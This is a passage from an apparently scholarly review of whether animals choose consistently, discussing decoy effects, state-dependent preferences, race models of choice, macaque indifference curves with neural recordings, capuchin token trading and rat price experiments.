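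The cameras recorded 110 usable visits. At the group level, the treatments made no significant difference to whether wallabies ate the target or the competitor first (p = 0.284, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatments had no effect). Because individual shifts can cancel out in group totals, the researchers also compared choices at the same plot. When the lidded food was present, wallabies tended to switch to the competitor at plots where the target had been eaten first in the two-food treatment, and to stay with the competitor where it had been eaten first (p = 0.044). Jarvis and colleagues could not identify individual animals, so these results describe plots rather than individuals. They argue that plots are a fair approximation because wallabies are solitary and few plots would fall within any one animal's range.

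The plot result is weaker evidence for a decoy effect than it looks. Suppose wallabies choose independently at each visit and take the competitor 60 per cent of the time, with or without a decoy. Then 60 per cent of those that had eaten the target will switch, compared with 40 per cent of those that had eaten the competitor. The preliminary tests found no significant preference between the two foods, but they could not rule out one of this size. Running the two-food treatment twice at each plot would show how uneven the switching is without a decoy.

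In the treatment with no lids, wallabies ate the best food first in only 8 of 32 visits, although they preferred it to either alternative in paired tests before and after. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that three foods in a forest full of other smells may have been too many to process. If so, the best food may have kept its value even though the wallabies failed to pick it out.

Diet might also have contributed to the effect of the lidded food. Wallabies at those plots had been able to eat the nitrogen-rich food for two days, while those in the two-food treatment had not. An animal that has had plenty of nitrogen might well favour the more sugary competitor. The effect was probably slight, since the containers in the preliminary tests held only 10 to 20 grams of dry food and a swamp wallaby weighs 13 to 17 kilograms. Even so, many decoy experiments on animals have this weakness in their design.

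### Separating decoys from hunger

Animals in foraging experiments have to learn about the options by experience, usually by eating, whereas people can be told about them. Animals that learn about different sets of options may therefore differ in how well fed they are when they choose. Schuck-Paim and colleagues designed their starling experiments to separate the effect of a decoy from the effect of the food eaten while learning about it.

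The birds chose between a larger amount of food after a longer delay and a smaller amount after a shorter delay. Both options gave 0.5 units of food per second of delay. Each of the two possible decoys, one large and slow and the other small and quick, gave only 0.25 units per second. But the birds also waited a minute between trials, and if we count that minute, large slow options give more food per second than small quick ones. Birds that trained with the large decoy therefore ate more over a session than birds that trained with the small one.

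The researchers first tested the effect of food intake without any decoys, giving the starlings extra food to mimic what each decoy would have added to their diet. The birds preferred the larger, later reward in both conditions, but significantly more strongly when they had eaten less, so intake alone was enough to change the strength of a preference.

They then trained two groups of six birds with the decoys. In one group, they let the decoys affect how much the birds ate. The preference for the larger reward was again stronger under low intake, though the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). When they compared two-option choices from one decoy's treatment with three-option choices from the other's, they found apparent violations of regularity and of independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the other group, they used extra food to equalise intake between treatments.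 The preference did not differ significantly between treatments (p = 0.68), and neither violation appeared.

The best test of the decoys themselves compares choices with and without the decoy within one treatment, because the bird's training and recent intake are then the same. The researchers found no significant effect in either group (p = 0.06 and p = 0.68). With so few birds, this is weak evidence that decoys have no effect, and the different p-values do not establish that the groups differed. The evidence that intake matters is stronger, because the researchers manipulated it directly and the birds' behaviour changed in other ways too. Birds that had eaten more took longer to start pecking. In the group with uncontrolled intake, the preference for the larger reward also grew faster over a session when the birds were eating less, as we would expect if they were becoming short of food.

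Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that extra food matters less to a well-fed bird, so it loses less by taking the poorer option and does so more often. They apply this to the hummingbird experiment, in which the decoy flower gave about 60 joules per second and the other two gave 82 and 92. A bird that split its feeding time evenly between the two better flowers would average about 87 joules per second, but one that spent a fifth of its time on the decoy would average about 81. The second bird might be slightly hungrier and so prefer the richest flower more strongly, and the birds did prefer it more strongly with the decoy there. The experiment did not measure hunger, so this is a hypothesis. The researchers say that testing it would require checking, for instance, whether the birds fed at longer or shorter intervals when the decoy was present. They don't claim that an animal's state explains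 every reported inconsistency.

### Starlings that mostly pass

Starlings choose very consistently when the options differ only in delay or only in the probability of a reward. In *Starlings uphold principles of economic rationality for delay and probability of reward*, Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik (2013) trained birds with five delays in one experiment and six probabilities in another, then let them choose from sets of two and three options. The birds' choices satisfied strong stochastic transitivity and did not violate independence.

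Most of the other starling results agree. Schuck-Paim's doctoral thesis, *The Starling as a Rational Decision-Maker* (2003), reports consistent preferences across several kinds of foraging problems, including choices between options with more than one attribute. She and Kacelnik published one of those experiments, in which the options differed in how much the delay varied, as *Rationality in risk-sensitive foraging choices by starlings* (2002). Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik also separated the options a bird had learned about from the options present when it chose. Without that separation, an experimenter cannot tell whether an added option affects the choice itself or what the bird has come to expect.

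Bateson (2002), in *Context-dependent foraging choices in risk-sensitive starlings*, found a partial exception. Her birds chose among a constant number of pellets, a variable number and a highly variable number. Their choices violated neither transitivity nor regularity, but they preferred their favourite over their second choice more strongly when all three options were available, which violates independence. She considers this compatible with birds valuing options relative to one another.

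Options that differ in only one attribute are a fairly easy test of consistency. An animal that always favours the shorter delay will order any set of delays consistently, even if it can't weigh delay against amount. The decoy experiments with jays and hummingbirds used options that differed in two attributes, so the consistent results for delay and probability don't contradict their findings.

### The same delay with two values

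A bird can choose consistently and still give different values to identical outcomes. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2013), in *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, showed this with four symbols, presented one at a time on pecking keys. Each symbol led to two food pellets after a delay. In one context, starlings met symbol A (5 seconds) or B (10 seconds). In another, they met C (10 seconds) or D (20 seconds). B and C therefore had identical outcomes, but B was the worse option in its context and C was the better option in its own.

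The researchers then occasionally presented symbols from different contexts together, and seven birds completed these tests. Between B and C, the birds chose C 69.7 per cent of the time on average, and every bird chose it more than half the time. Between A and C, each of which had been the better option in its training context, they chose C only 19.8 per cent of the time. So the birds usually chose the shorter delay when both options had ranked equally in training, and they usually chose the option that had ranked higher when the delays were equal.

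Hunger at the moment of choice cannot explain the preference for C over B, because a bird is equally hungry whichever symbol it chooses. The researchers had also adjusted the waits between trials so that food arrived at the same rate in the two contexts. To check whether the birds had misremembered the delays, the researchers sometimes left a symbol on for a minute without giving food and recorded when the birds pecked fastest. Pecking peaked at about the right time for every symbol, and the patterns for B and C did not differ significantly.

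Vasconcelos and colleagues think a symbol gains value from how much it improves a bird's prospects when the bird meets it. C would therefore gain more value than B, because C was better than D and B was worse than A. Hunger during learning could have a similar effect. A forager will usually be hungrier when it eats prey that takes longer to find, so it may remember that prey as more rewarding than equally nutritious prey that was easy to find.

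B and C have the same amount and the same delay, so no scale defined only over amounts and delays can fit the preference for C over B. A scale defined over the symbols could fit it, with A highest, then C, then B. The birds' choices among these symbols may be orderly, but an experimenter who knew only the amounts and delays could not predict them.

Learning about an option alongside a better one may sometimes raise its value rather than lower it. In his chapter *Transitive inference in animals*, Allen describes pigeons that learned two pairs of stimuli. In one pair, choosing the better stimulus always brought a reward, and in the other, it brought a reward half the time. The other stimulus in each pair was never rewarded. When the pigeons later had to choose between the two unrewarded stimuli, they tended to choose the one that had been paired with the always-rewarded stimulus. Some of that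 stimulus's value seems to have transferred to its partner. The starlings' less valued symbol had also shared a context with a better one, but the two had not appeared together in training. Whether a better alternative raises or lowers a stimulus's value may therefore depend on how animals encounter the two during learning.

### Choosing information over food

Starlings will also give up a large share of their food for information they cannot use. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, gave six starlings two options, each with an outcome 10 seconds after the choice. One gave food 20 per cent of the time and immediately showed the bird a signal of whether food would come. The other gave food 50 per cent of the time, but its signals did not indicate whether food would come. The birds came to choose the informative option 99.9 per cent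 of the time, and so got 60 per cent less food than they could have had.

The preference was just as strong when the researchers cut the informative option's chance of food to 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, the birds still chose it about 75 per cent of the time on average, though they varied so much that this did not differ significantly from chance. They abandoned it when it never gave food. The birds understood the signals, because when given a direct choice between them, they preferred the signal for certain food to the uninformative ones, and the uninformative ones to the signal for no food.

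The proposed explanation is that a predator in the wild stops chasing prey once it knows the prey will escape. In the laboratory, a starling that sees the signal for no food still has to wait out the 10 seconds, but it may leave that wait out when it values the options. Suppose it chooses each option ten times. The informative option yields two rewards in 100 seconds of waiting, but if the bird counts only the 20 seconds before those rewards, the option seems to yield one every 10 seconds. The uninformative option yields five rewards in 100 seconds, and the bird has to count all 100, so the option seems to yield one every 20 seconds. On this account, the timing of the information should matter, and it did. Starlings no longer preferred the option with less food when the information came only just before the outcome.

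The explanation also assumes that the birds ignore the time between opportunities when they choose, which Vasconcelos and colleagues offer as an approximation to how animals behave. A real predator has to search for each prey. With the probabilities and delay from the experiment, an animal that could abandon hopeless chases would get more food from the informative option only if it found new prey in less than about 3.3 seconds on average. With longer searches, it would do better with the uninformative option, so the preference is not generally the best policy in the wild. We would expect the preference from a bird that ignores both the search and the hopeless waits when it values the options.

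The birds are still consistent in the economist's sense, because a scale that ranks the informative option above the other fits their choices very well. But that scale doesn't rank options by how much food they bring.

### A race between options

Starlings may make orderly choices without comparing the options, according to the sequential choice model proposed by Kacelnik's group. The group reasons that independently scattered prey seldom turn up at the same moment, so natural selection should mostly have shaped how a forager responds to one prey at a time. In the model, when a starling meets an option alone, some internal process builds up until the bird acts, and it does so faster for options that are rich compared with the bird's surroundings. When two options appear together, the process for each runs independently, and the bird takes whichever option triggers a response first.

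Suppose a starling has learned three symbols, and its response time to each is equally likely to be any of three values.

| Symbol | Possible response times when alone (seconds) |
|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 |
| B | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 |
| C | 2.2, 3.2, 4.2 |

If A and B appear together, there are nine equally likely pairs of times, and A's is shorter in six of them. The bird therefore takes A over B two-thirds of the time. By the same count, it takes B over C two-thirds of the time and A over C eight-ninths. These choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, although the bird never compares the symbols.

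If all three appear together, A wins in 17 of the 27 combinations, B in 8 and C in 2. Adding C lowers A's share from 67 to 63 per cent and B's from 33 to 30. Regularity holds in any race of this kind, because an added option can take wins from A or B but can't give them any. Independence of irrelevant alternatives fails slightly, since the odds of A over B rise from 2 to about 2.1. So the stronger preference that Bateson found among three options is not, by itself, evidence that starlings compare them. A race could explain the jays and hummingbirds that violated regularity only if the decoy also changed how fast they responded to the other options, perhaps by changing their hunger.

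The model predicts that starlings respond faster when choosing between two options than when they see only one, especially when they choose the poorer option. In the example, the bird takes 2 seconds on average to respond to A alone and 2.5 seconds to respond to B alone. When both appear and A wins, A's average is 1.67 seconds, because its slower responses tend to lose. When B wins, its average is 1.83 seconds. If starlings compared the options before choosing, we would expect choices to take longer. Monteiro and colleagues tested this in their 2020 study with six combinations of amount and delay. On average, the birds responded faster in choices than to single options, or about equally fast, and response times fell most for the least preferred options.

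In the same study, when two options gave the same amount of food per second of delay, starlings preferred the larger, later one, so they were not simply impatient. The scale that best fitted their ranking divides the amount of food by the sum of the delay and 8 per cent of the wait between trials. This is close to the rate of food intake, but it gives little weight to the wait between trials, which is the same for all the options.

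The race model explains the direction of preferences better than their strength. In the 2013 study with two contexts, response times to single symbols predicted that starlings would choose C over B 70.3 per cent of the time, almost exactly the observed figure. They also predicted 37.9 per cent for C over A, but the birds chose C only 19.8 per cent of the time. This preference for the shorter delay was stronger than an independent race would produce, possibly because the birds compared the options when choosing.

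A race does not guarantee transitivity either. Suppose the possible times are 2, 4 and 9 seconds for one symbol, 3, 5 and 7 for another, and 1, 6 and 8 for a third. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of nine pairings. So transitive choices depend on how response times are distributed, as well as on the absence of comparison. Starlings' choices have been transitive so far, which suggests that their response times are not distributed like those in the example.

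### When state could explain anything

A change of appetite can explain a reversal like the one Sulis described between french fries and pasta. But if we may assume a new bodily state whenever choices conflict, we can make any choices look consistent, because each trial could have its own state with its own ranking. Kacelnik has raised this worry himself. In a note to Allen's chapter, the volume's editors summarise him as saying that transitivity rules out very little behaviour if preferences may depend on state or context.

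This worry applies to a 2001 experiment by Waite on gray jays. One group first made 25 choices between one raisin and three, and collected about 62 raisins on average. Another group chose between two single raisins and collected about 25. Both groups then chose between one raisin 0.3 metres inside a tube and three raisins 0.7 metres inside another. Going deeper presumably seemed more dangerous to the jays. Those that had collected fewer raisins were more willing to go deep for three. Waite attributed this to the earlier options, but Schuck-Paim and colleagues reply that these jays had smaller hoards and therefore more to gain from a large reward.

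That reply implies that jays with bigger hoards should be more cautious. But when researchers gave gray jays extra food for their hoards, the birds tended to become more willing to risk danger for food. Nevai and colleagues (2007) call this result counterintuitive and explain it with a model in which the hoard affects how much risk is worth taking. Each explanation may be right for its own experiment, since the value of extra food could rise over one range of hoard sizes and fall over another. But if a larger hoard can make a jay either bolder or more cautious, we can't predict its behavior from a change in state unless we know the hoard's size and which effect extra food has at that size.

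A test becomes possible again if researchers measure state independently of the choices they want to explain. They could record body weight, the amount and type of food eaten beforehand, or the size of a hoard. Response time is less suitable as the only measure, because in the race model it also depends on the option's value. They would then have to work out how state affects preference before introducing a decoy, as Schuck-Paim and colleagues did when they varied the starlings' food without one. Their hypothesis would have failed if a decoy had still changed the birds' preferences once intake was equal, because differences in intake could not have explained the change.

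Two animals that have eaten the same amount may still differ in the nutrients they ate or the options they have learned to expect. Expectations are the harder problem because, as in McNamara's model, any option can be a clue to later ones. An experimenter who counted such clues as a change of state could again explain away any decoy effect. Training every animal with the same options limits the problem, but the options offered in the test could still change what an animal expects.

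An experimenter could give the jays hoards of several known sizes and measure how deep they will go for three raisins at each size, then add a decoy while holding the hoard constant. If the jays' preference still changed, hoard size could not be the reason. If it changed only when the hoard did, and changed back when the hoard returned to its earlier size, that would be good evidence for a stable scale of value that depends on the bird's state.

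## Trade-offs and value signals in monkeys

Researchers can control a laboratory monkey's options and bodily state far better than a wild jay's. Wolfram Schultz's group at the University of Cambridge has trained macaques to make hundreds of choices a day, which lets the group map one animal's preferences in detail and look for neurons whose activity varies with them.

### Drawing an indifference curve

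In *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility compatible with basic principles*, Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017) gave two rhesus macaques choices between two bundles of the same two liquids in different amounts. Each bundle appeared on a touchscreen as two rectangles, one for each liquid, and the height of a bar in each rectangle showed how much of that liquid the monkey would get. The monkey touched one bundle and then drank its contents.

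To measure how much of one liquid a monkey would give up for more of the other, the researchers kept one bundle fixed and varied the second until the monkey chose each half the time. *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2019) gives an example from the same two monkeys. The fixed bundle held 0.8 millilitres of blackcurrant juice and no grape juice. The second held 0.3 millilitres of grape juice and one of five amounts of blackcurrant. Over 80 trials, the monkey chose the second bundle more often the more blackcurrant it contained, and a curve fitted to those choices crossed 50 per cent at 0.3 millilitres of blackcurrant. The monkey was therefore willing to give up 0.5 millilitres of blackcurrant for 0.3 of grape.

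That combination is an indifference point. Repeating the procedure with other amounts of grape juice gives more points, all as good to the monkey as the same fixed bundle, and a smooth line through them is an indifference curve. A better fixed bundle gives a higher curve. The slope of a curve is the rate at which the monkey trades one drink for the other. On its highest curve, one monkey gave up about 0.2 millilitres of blackcurrant juice for 0.1 millilitres of grape juice, so it valued grape about twice as much as blackcurrant. The other monkey gave up the same amount of blackcurrant juice for 0.4 millilitres of water.

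None of the fitted curves crossed. A crossing would have implied contradictory preferences, because the bundle at that point would be exactly as good as the bundles on both curves, even though the monkey preferred one curve to the other. The curves also predicted choices that the researchers had not used to draw them. The 228 new indifference points fell on average within 0.02 to 0.04 millilitres of their predicted positions. Repeated measurements of the same point agreed closely.

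### What the consistency tests could catch

The monkeys' choices varied from trial to trial, so Pastor-Bernier and colleagues counted how often a monkey took a bundle from a lower curve over one at least two curves higher. In 41 tests, this happened on at most 6.25 per cent of trials. But the better bundle in these tests held more of both liquids, so any monkey that wanted more to drink would have passed. Six other tests were harder because the better bundle held less of one liquid. In those, the monkeys took the worse bundle on 0 to 13 per cent of trials, usually no more often than when the bundles were only one curve apart, which is roughly the pattern that strong stochastic transitivity requires. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (2025) likewise reports no cycles in individual macaques choosing among five liquids, counting any majority of choices as a preference.

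The researchers also tested the economist Kenneth Arrow's version of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, which requires the best of three options to remain the best when one of the others is removed. The monkeys passed, but this test was much easier than the decoy tests that jays and hummingbirds failed. The best bundle lay well above the indifference curve that the other two shared. The test also depended only on which bundle the monkeys chose most often, whereas independence of irrelevant alternatives constrains the odds of choosing one option over another.

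Pastor-Bernier and colleagues suggest that the monkeys may also have lacked the context effects common in people because, after months with the full range of bundles, they treated each small set as part of that range. The monkeys had spent four to six months learning the task before the neural recordings began. Because each animal made so many choices, the evidence that these two monkeys were consistent is much better than the evidence for any individual roundworm. It is weaker as evidence about untrained macaques or macaques in general.

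### Gambles and cardinal utility

Indifference curves give only an ordinal scale, so researchers use gambles to measure cardinal utility. Suppose no juice has a utility of 0 and 0.5 millilitres has a utility of 1. If a monkey is indifferent between 0.25 millilitres for certain and a 60 per cent chance of 0.5 millilitres, the smaller drink has a utility of 0.6 for that monkey. This method relies on two axioms besides completeness and transitivity. One is continuity, which requires that if a chooser ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A monkey that always chose the largest possible drink, however unlikely, would violate continuity, and researchers couldn't assign the smaller drink a utility because no probability would make the monkey indifferent.

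The independence axiom requires that mixing both options with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, not change the preference between them. In the example, we could halve both chances of a drink, leaving a choice between a 50 per cent chance of 0.25 millilitres and a 30 per cent chance of 0.5 millilitres. The monkey should still be indifferent. If it now prefers the 30 per cent chance, the smaller drink's utility must be below 0.6, so the two tests give different values for the same drink.

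*Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* (Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues, 2021) tested four macaques, and all four complied with continuity. As the gamble's chance of yielding the better drink rose, their choices shifted from the middle option to the gamble, passing through a point of indifference. Each animal had first made more than 10,000 training choices, and the researchers began collecting data only once its preferences looked stable. The result is therefore poor evidence that macaques' preferences are stable without such training.

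The monkeys' choices fit the independence axiom less well. Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022), in *Risky choice*, tested three macaques and found few outright reversals, in which a monkey mostly chose one gamble at first and mostly the other after both gambles were changed in the same way. But the percentage of choices for each gamble often shifted substantially, by amounts comparable to those reported for people.

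Some of these shifts could occur without violating the axiom. Halving both chances also halves the difference in expected utility between the gambles, so a monkey that obeyed the axiom but made random errors would choose closer to 50–50. The researchers' other test avoids this problem by moving the same amount of probability from the middle drink to no drink in both gambles, which leaves the difference in expected utility unchanged. If the monkeys obeyed the axiom and their level of error was constant, the percentages should stay the same, but their choices shifted significantly in some versions of this test too.

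A model with probability weighting explained the choices better than expected utility did. In such a model, a monkey might treat a 30 per cent chance as if it were 35 per cent, but treat 50 and 60 per cent chances as exactly what they are. It would then be indifferent in the first part of the example and prefer the gamble in the second. The drinks can still have cardinal utilities, but researchers have to estimate the probability weighting along with them.

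Macaques often prefer a gamble for juice to a guaranteed amount equal to the gamble's average. A utility curve that gets steeper as the amount of juice increases would describe this preference. *Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys* points out that such a curve can describe attitudes to risk without accurately modeling the process that produces them.

### Hungry marmosets

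Yamada (2017), in *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, tested whether preferences persist when bodily state changes. Six marmosets chose between pairs drawn from five foods when sated, when moderately fed and when hungry. In each state, each marmoset saw all ten pairs twice, with the foods' sides swapped the second time.

Yamada then looked for cycles among every set of three foods. On average, 15.8 per cent of the possible triples were cyclic when the marmosets were sated, 15.4 per cent when they were moderately fed and 5.4 per cent when they were hungry. Random choice would produce 25 per cent, so hungry marmosets were much more consistent than chance, while sated ones were closer to it. The marmosets also chose differently the second time for about 43 per cent of pairs when sated and 30 per cent when hungry, compared with 50 per cent for random choice. A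 marmoset that always went to the same side would choose differently every time, so some of the inconsistency may come from favouring one side.

Yamada concludes that the marmosets' preferences stayed stable and that hunger made their choices less random. He infers stability because the number of times each marmoset chose each food did not differ significantly between hunger states. But each marmoset made only 20 choices per state, so the test could have missed a real change. The scores correlated only 0.40 to 0.53 between states. At 0.40, scores in one state account for 16 per cent of the variation in the other.

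The low correlations don't refute him either, because scores based on so few choices would be noisy even if nothing had changed. Testing the marmosets twice in the same state would show how high the correlation could be. If scores from two sated tests correlated no better than scores from a sated test and a hungry one, his claim would look much stronger.

There is better evidence that each marmoset's tastes partly persisted across the three states. Each animal's scores were more similar to each other than to other marmosets' scores. For example, one marmoset never chose banana in any state, while another often did.

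It is harder to tell whether hunger reduced the noise or strengthened the preferences. If hunger doubled the difference in value between bread and apple, a marmoset would choose bread more reliably, just as it would if hunger halved the noise. Yamada raises the possibility that hunger increases the value of food. Schuck-Paim and colleagues' explanation for the starlings would also apply, since a well-fed animal loses little by taking the food it likes less.

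Filling up on one food has a different effect. When Pastor-Bernier and colleagues gave their macaques 100 to 175 millilitres of grape juice before testing, the monkeys gave up disproportionately less blackcurrant juice to get more grape juice. Their rate of exchange had changed, so no single set of indifference curves described their choices both with and without the grape juice beforehand.

### The capuchin token market

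In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?* (2006), Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos gave capuchin monkeys tokens to trade with people for food. At first, one token bought a slice of apple or one piece of a second food, either gelatin or grape. Later, the researchers halved the price of apple and adjusted the number of tokens. The table gives the average purchases that Allen, Dziewulski and Rehbeck calculated from the original data in *Making sense of monkey business* (2021), and the share of tokens implied by those purchases.

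| Capuchin | Apple and other food before | Apple and other food after | Tokens spent on apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG | 6.08 and 5.92 | 9.00 and 4.50 | 51%, then 50% |
| FL | 5.64 and 6.36 | 13.86 and 3.07 | 47%, then 69% |
| NN | 5.00 and 7.00 | 12.80 and 3.60 | 42%, then 64% |

All three sets of averages satisfy GARP. For FL and NN, this reflects a real response to price, because they spent a larger share of their tokens on apple once it was cheaper. AG kept splitting its tokens almost equally, like the imaginary creature that always spends half its budget on each fruit. A monkey that handed over tokens at random would have produced the same averages as AG.

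Allen and colleagues also checked the individual choices and found that two of the three capuchins made choices that conflicted with each other. The third, NN, did not, but it had the fewest chances to do so. Its 6 choices at the first prices and 10 at the second gave 60 pairs that could conflict, compared with 264 for AG. All three animals' choices were compatible with a model in which a monkey's preferences change from one occasion to the next. The data are not enough to tell such a monkey from one that cares only about its average purchases.

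Capuchins responded to prices even more strongly in another experiment. *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects* describes seven monkeys that had no significant preference between two brands until one became cheaper. They then chose the cheaper brand on 70 to 98 per cent of trials.

Chen and his colleagues also tested whether the way a seller presented food affected its value to capuchins. Two sellers each handed over one piece of apple half the time and two pieces the other half. One first showed a single piece and sometimes added another, while the other first showed two and sometimes took one away. The capuchins preferred the seller who first showed one piece. They apparently judged the food against a reference point, the amount they first saw.

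This violates a principle called invariance, which Stevens (2010) explains with a banana and an apple. A monkey that has both and must give one up should keep the one it would have picked in a free choice. Similarly, a monkey should have no preference between two sellers who deliver the same food equally often. A utility function defined over the food alone can't explain such a preference, but one that also included what each seller first displayed could.

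The capuchins' response to prices is compatible with this. The price experiment changed how much food a token could buy, while the two-seller experiment changed what the monkey saw before it received the same food. A budget test can't detect a reference point that stays constant throughout the test.

### When more food adds nothing

GARP applies to a chooser that prefers more of each good to less. In *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, D'Onofrio, Gastaldi and Addessi (2025) tested something close to this assumption by offering twelve capuchins either a favourite food alone or the same food with a less liked one. A monkey shows the selective-value effect if adding the second food does not make the offer more attractive.

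As a group, the capuchins preferred the two foods together in every condition, but some individuals showed no significant preference. The number that did so depended on how much the monkeys liked the added food and how long they waited between trials.

| Added food | 10 seconds between trials | 30 seconds between trials |
|---|---|---|
| Liked nearly as much as the favourite | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
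| Liked much less | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

Most of the capuchins ate the disliked food whenever they received it alone, and the rest nearly always did. The monkeys also generally preferred two pieces of the same food to one, so they could tell the amounts apart. The disliked food therefore had some value by itself, but for some monkeys an extra piece of it apparently added little or no value when served with the favourite.

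A monkey that shows no preference between its favourite food alone and the favourite with an extra violates the assumption that more is better, but its ranking can still be consistent. It could rank those two options equally, and both above the extra alone, without any cycle. The lack of preference does undermine inferences from budgets, because GARP relies on the assumption that spare money could always have bought a better bundle, which is false if more food adds nothing.

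Most of the macaques' indifference curves sloped downwards, but those for lemon juice, yoghurt and salt water sloped upwards, because a monkey wanted more blackcurrant juice to make up for each increase in these liquids. A utility function can still describe such choices if its value falls as the amount of these liquids rises.

The capuchin result is less clear because failing to find a preference doesn't establish that a monkey is indifferent. Time may also matter. Eating the extra food delays the next chance to get the favourite, and the capuchins chose the combination more often when the wait between trials was longer anyway. If the delay makes the combination less attractive, the assumption that more of a good thing is better may hold once we count time as well as food.

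### Neurons that follow the curves

If a monkey's brain computes the value of a bundle, some of its neurons might respond equally to all bundles on one indifference curve and differently to bundles on higher curves. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues looked for such neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. While the two macaques chose between bundles, 391 of the recorded neurons responded to some part of the task. Of these, 152 (39 per cent) met the researchers' criteria for this pattern. Most of the 152 fired more for better bundles, and the others fired less.

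One neuron fired more for a preferred bundle than for either of two alternatives on a lower indifference curve. The preferred bundle had less blackcurrant than one alternative and less grape than the other, so the neuron could not have been tracking the amount of just one juice. Across the neurons that met the criteria, the exchange rates implied by their firing matched those in the monkeys' choices. Other neurons each tracked one juice, and their combined activity also followed the curves fairly closely.

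Another 57 of the 391 neurons (15 per cent) did not fit this pattern, because they responded differently to bundles on the same curve. For the neurons that did fit, the evidence of equal responses is partly a failure to find a significant difference. As a second check, the researchers had a computer classifier try to identify bundles from the neurons' firing. It distinguished bundles on different curves with more than 80 per cent accuracy, but did no better than chance with bundles on the same curve.

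### Is the signal utility?

The recordings support the realist reading better than choices can, because neurons in these two macaques tracked the value of a bundle, and their firing rates were not calculated from the animals' choices. In *Smarter than humans*, Stauffer, Lak and Pastor-Bernier argue more broadly that neural signals reflect rational preferences, including those from dopamine neurons, which are better known for their role in learning.

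But a signal can follow value without being what the monkey uses to choose. A monkey that expects a better drink may be more alert, and its alertness would also rise from one indifference curve to the next and stay level along each one. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues found that firing was related to gaze direction in only 11 of 441 neurons, which makes eye movements an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out a general increase in attention or arousal. Punishments could help separate value from attention, because the threat of an air puff to the face should attract attention while lowering an option's value, but the study did not include any.

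Expected action is a less plausible explanation for the firing. The monkey made the same kind of reach for every bundle, and the firing did not depend on which side a bundle was on. A monkey might still prepare to reach more vigorously for a better drink.

Some of the signals may also result from the choice. Of the 152 neurons, 51 tracked the value of whichever bundle the monkey chose, regardless of the alternative. A neuron can't signal the value of the chosen bundle until the choice is at least under way, so these neurons are unlikely to cause the decision. The neurons that track one juice are more likely causes, because the brain could combine their signals before choosing. Recording can't show whether it does, so an experimenter would have to change the neurons' firing and see whether the monkey's choices shifted as predicted.

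Training could explain part of the result but probably not all of it. The monkeys had to learn what the bars meant, and months of practice may have taught their brains to combine two bars into one signal. But the researchers did not reward any particular rate of exchange, because a monkey always got the bundle it chose. The training gave it no reason to value grape juice twice as much as blackcurrant, so that preference was probably the monkey's own.

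The researchers stopped recording when a monkey's choices showed that it was becoming full, and for the same reason they excluded trials from 163 of the 694 neurons they had recorded. The neurons' match with the curves therefore applies to monkeys whose appetite had not yet changed. The researchers also tested 56 neurons with sets of two and three bundles, and 30 of them responded most strongly to the best bundle in both. The response to that bundle differed significantly between the sets in 14 of these neurons, but not in the other 16. Some neurons may therefore signal a bundle's value regardless of the alternatives, while others signal something that depends on them.

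## Demand, reward and wanting in rats

Economists have tested how rats respond to prices. In a typical experiment, a rat had two levers that delivered different drinks, and its budget was the number of presses available in a session. The experimenters set the price of each drink by changing how many presses a serving took or how much drink each press released. *Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals* (Kagel, Battalio and colleagues, 1975) found that animals bought more of a good when its price fell and less when its price rose.

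### Keeping the old choice affordable

When the price of a good rises, a shopper may buy less of it because other goods are now a better deal. Economists call this the substitution effect. The shopper's money also buys less overall, and this income effect can either raise or lower purchases of the good. Kagel and Battalio isolated the substitution effect by adjusting a rat's budget whenever they changed prices, so that it was just enough to buy what the rat had bought before.

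*Budget Constraints Affect Male Rats' Choices between Differently Priced Commodities* (van Wingerden, Marx and Kalenscher, 2015) gives a worked example with nosepokes as currency. Suppose a rat with 160 pokes buys 30 servings of chocolate soymilk and 10 of vanilla, at 4 pokes each. The price of chocolate then rises to 5 pokes and vanilla falls to 3. The old combination now costs 180 pokes, so the researchers raise the budget to 180. If the rat then buys less chocolate, it can't be because the budget is too small for the old combination.

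The adjustment also makes this a test of GARP. With the new budget, the rat could buy 33 chocolates and 5 vanillas. It could also have bought that combination at the old prices, for 152 of its 160 pokes, but it chose something else. Buying it now, when the old combination is still affordable, would contradict the earlier choice. A consistent rat can therefore keep its old combination or move towards the cheaper drink, but not towards the more expensive one.

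Kagel, Battalio and Green (1995), in *Commodity-choice behavior I*, report that compensated price rises consistently reduced consumption, as the theory requires. Sarbaum, Polachek and Spear (1999), in *The Effects of Price Changes on Alcohol Consumption in Alcohol-Experienced Rats*, give figures for individual animals. They halved the price of one drink by doubling the amount delivered per press, and cut the budget from 80 presses to between 73 and 76. The table shows two rats' average daily intake over about a month at each set of prices. Each rat had two daily sessions, one with two sweet drinks and one in which the relatively more expensive drink contained alcohol.

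| Rat and session | Dearer drink (ml) | Cheaper drink (ml) | Presses spent on dearer drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat 2, no alcohol | 3.21, then 1.67 | 0.79, then 3.96 | 80%, then 46% |
| Rat 2, alcohol | 3.55, then 3.31 | 0.39, then 0.88 | 90%, then 88% |
| Rat 3, no alcohol | 3.52, then 1.59 | 0.48, then 4.41 | 88%, then 42% |
| Rat 3, alcohol | 3.48, then 3.12 | 0.52, then 1.36 | 87%, then 82% |

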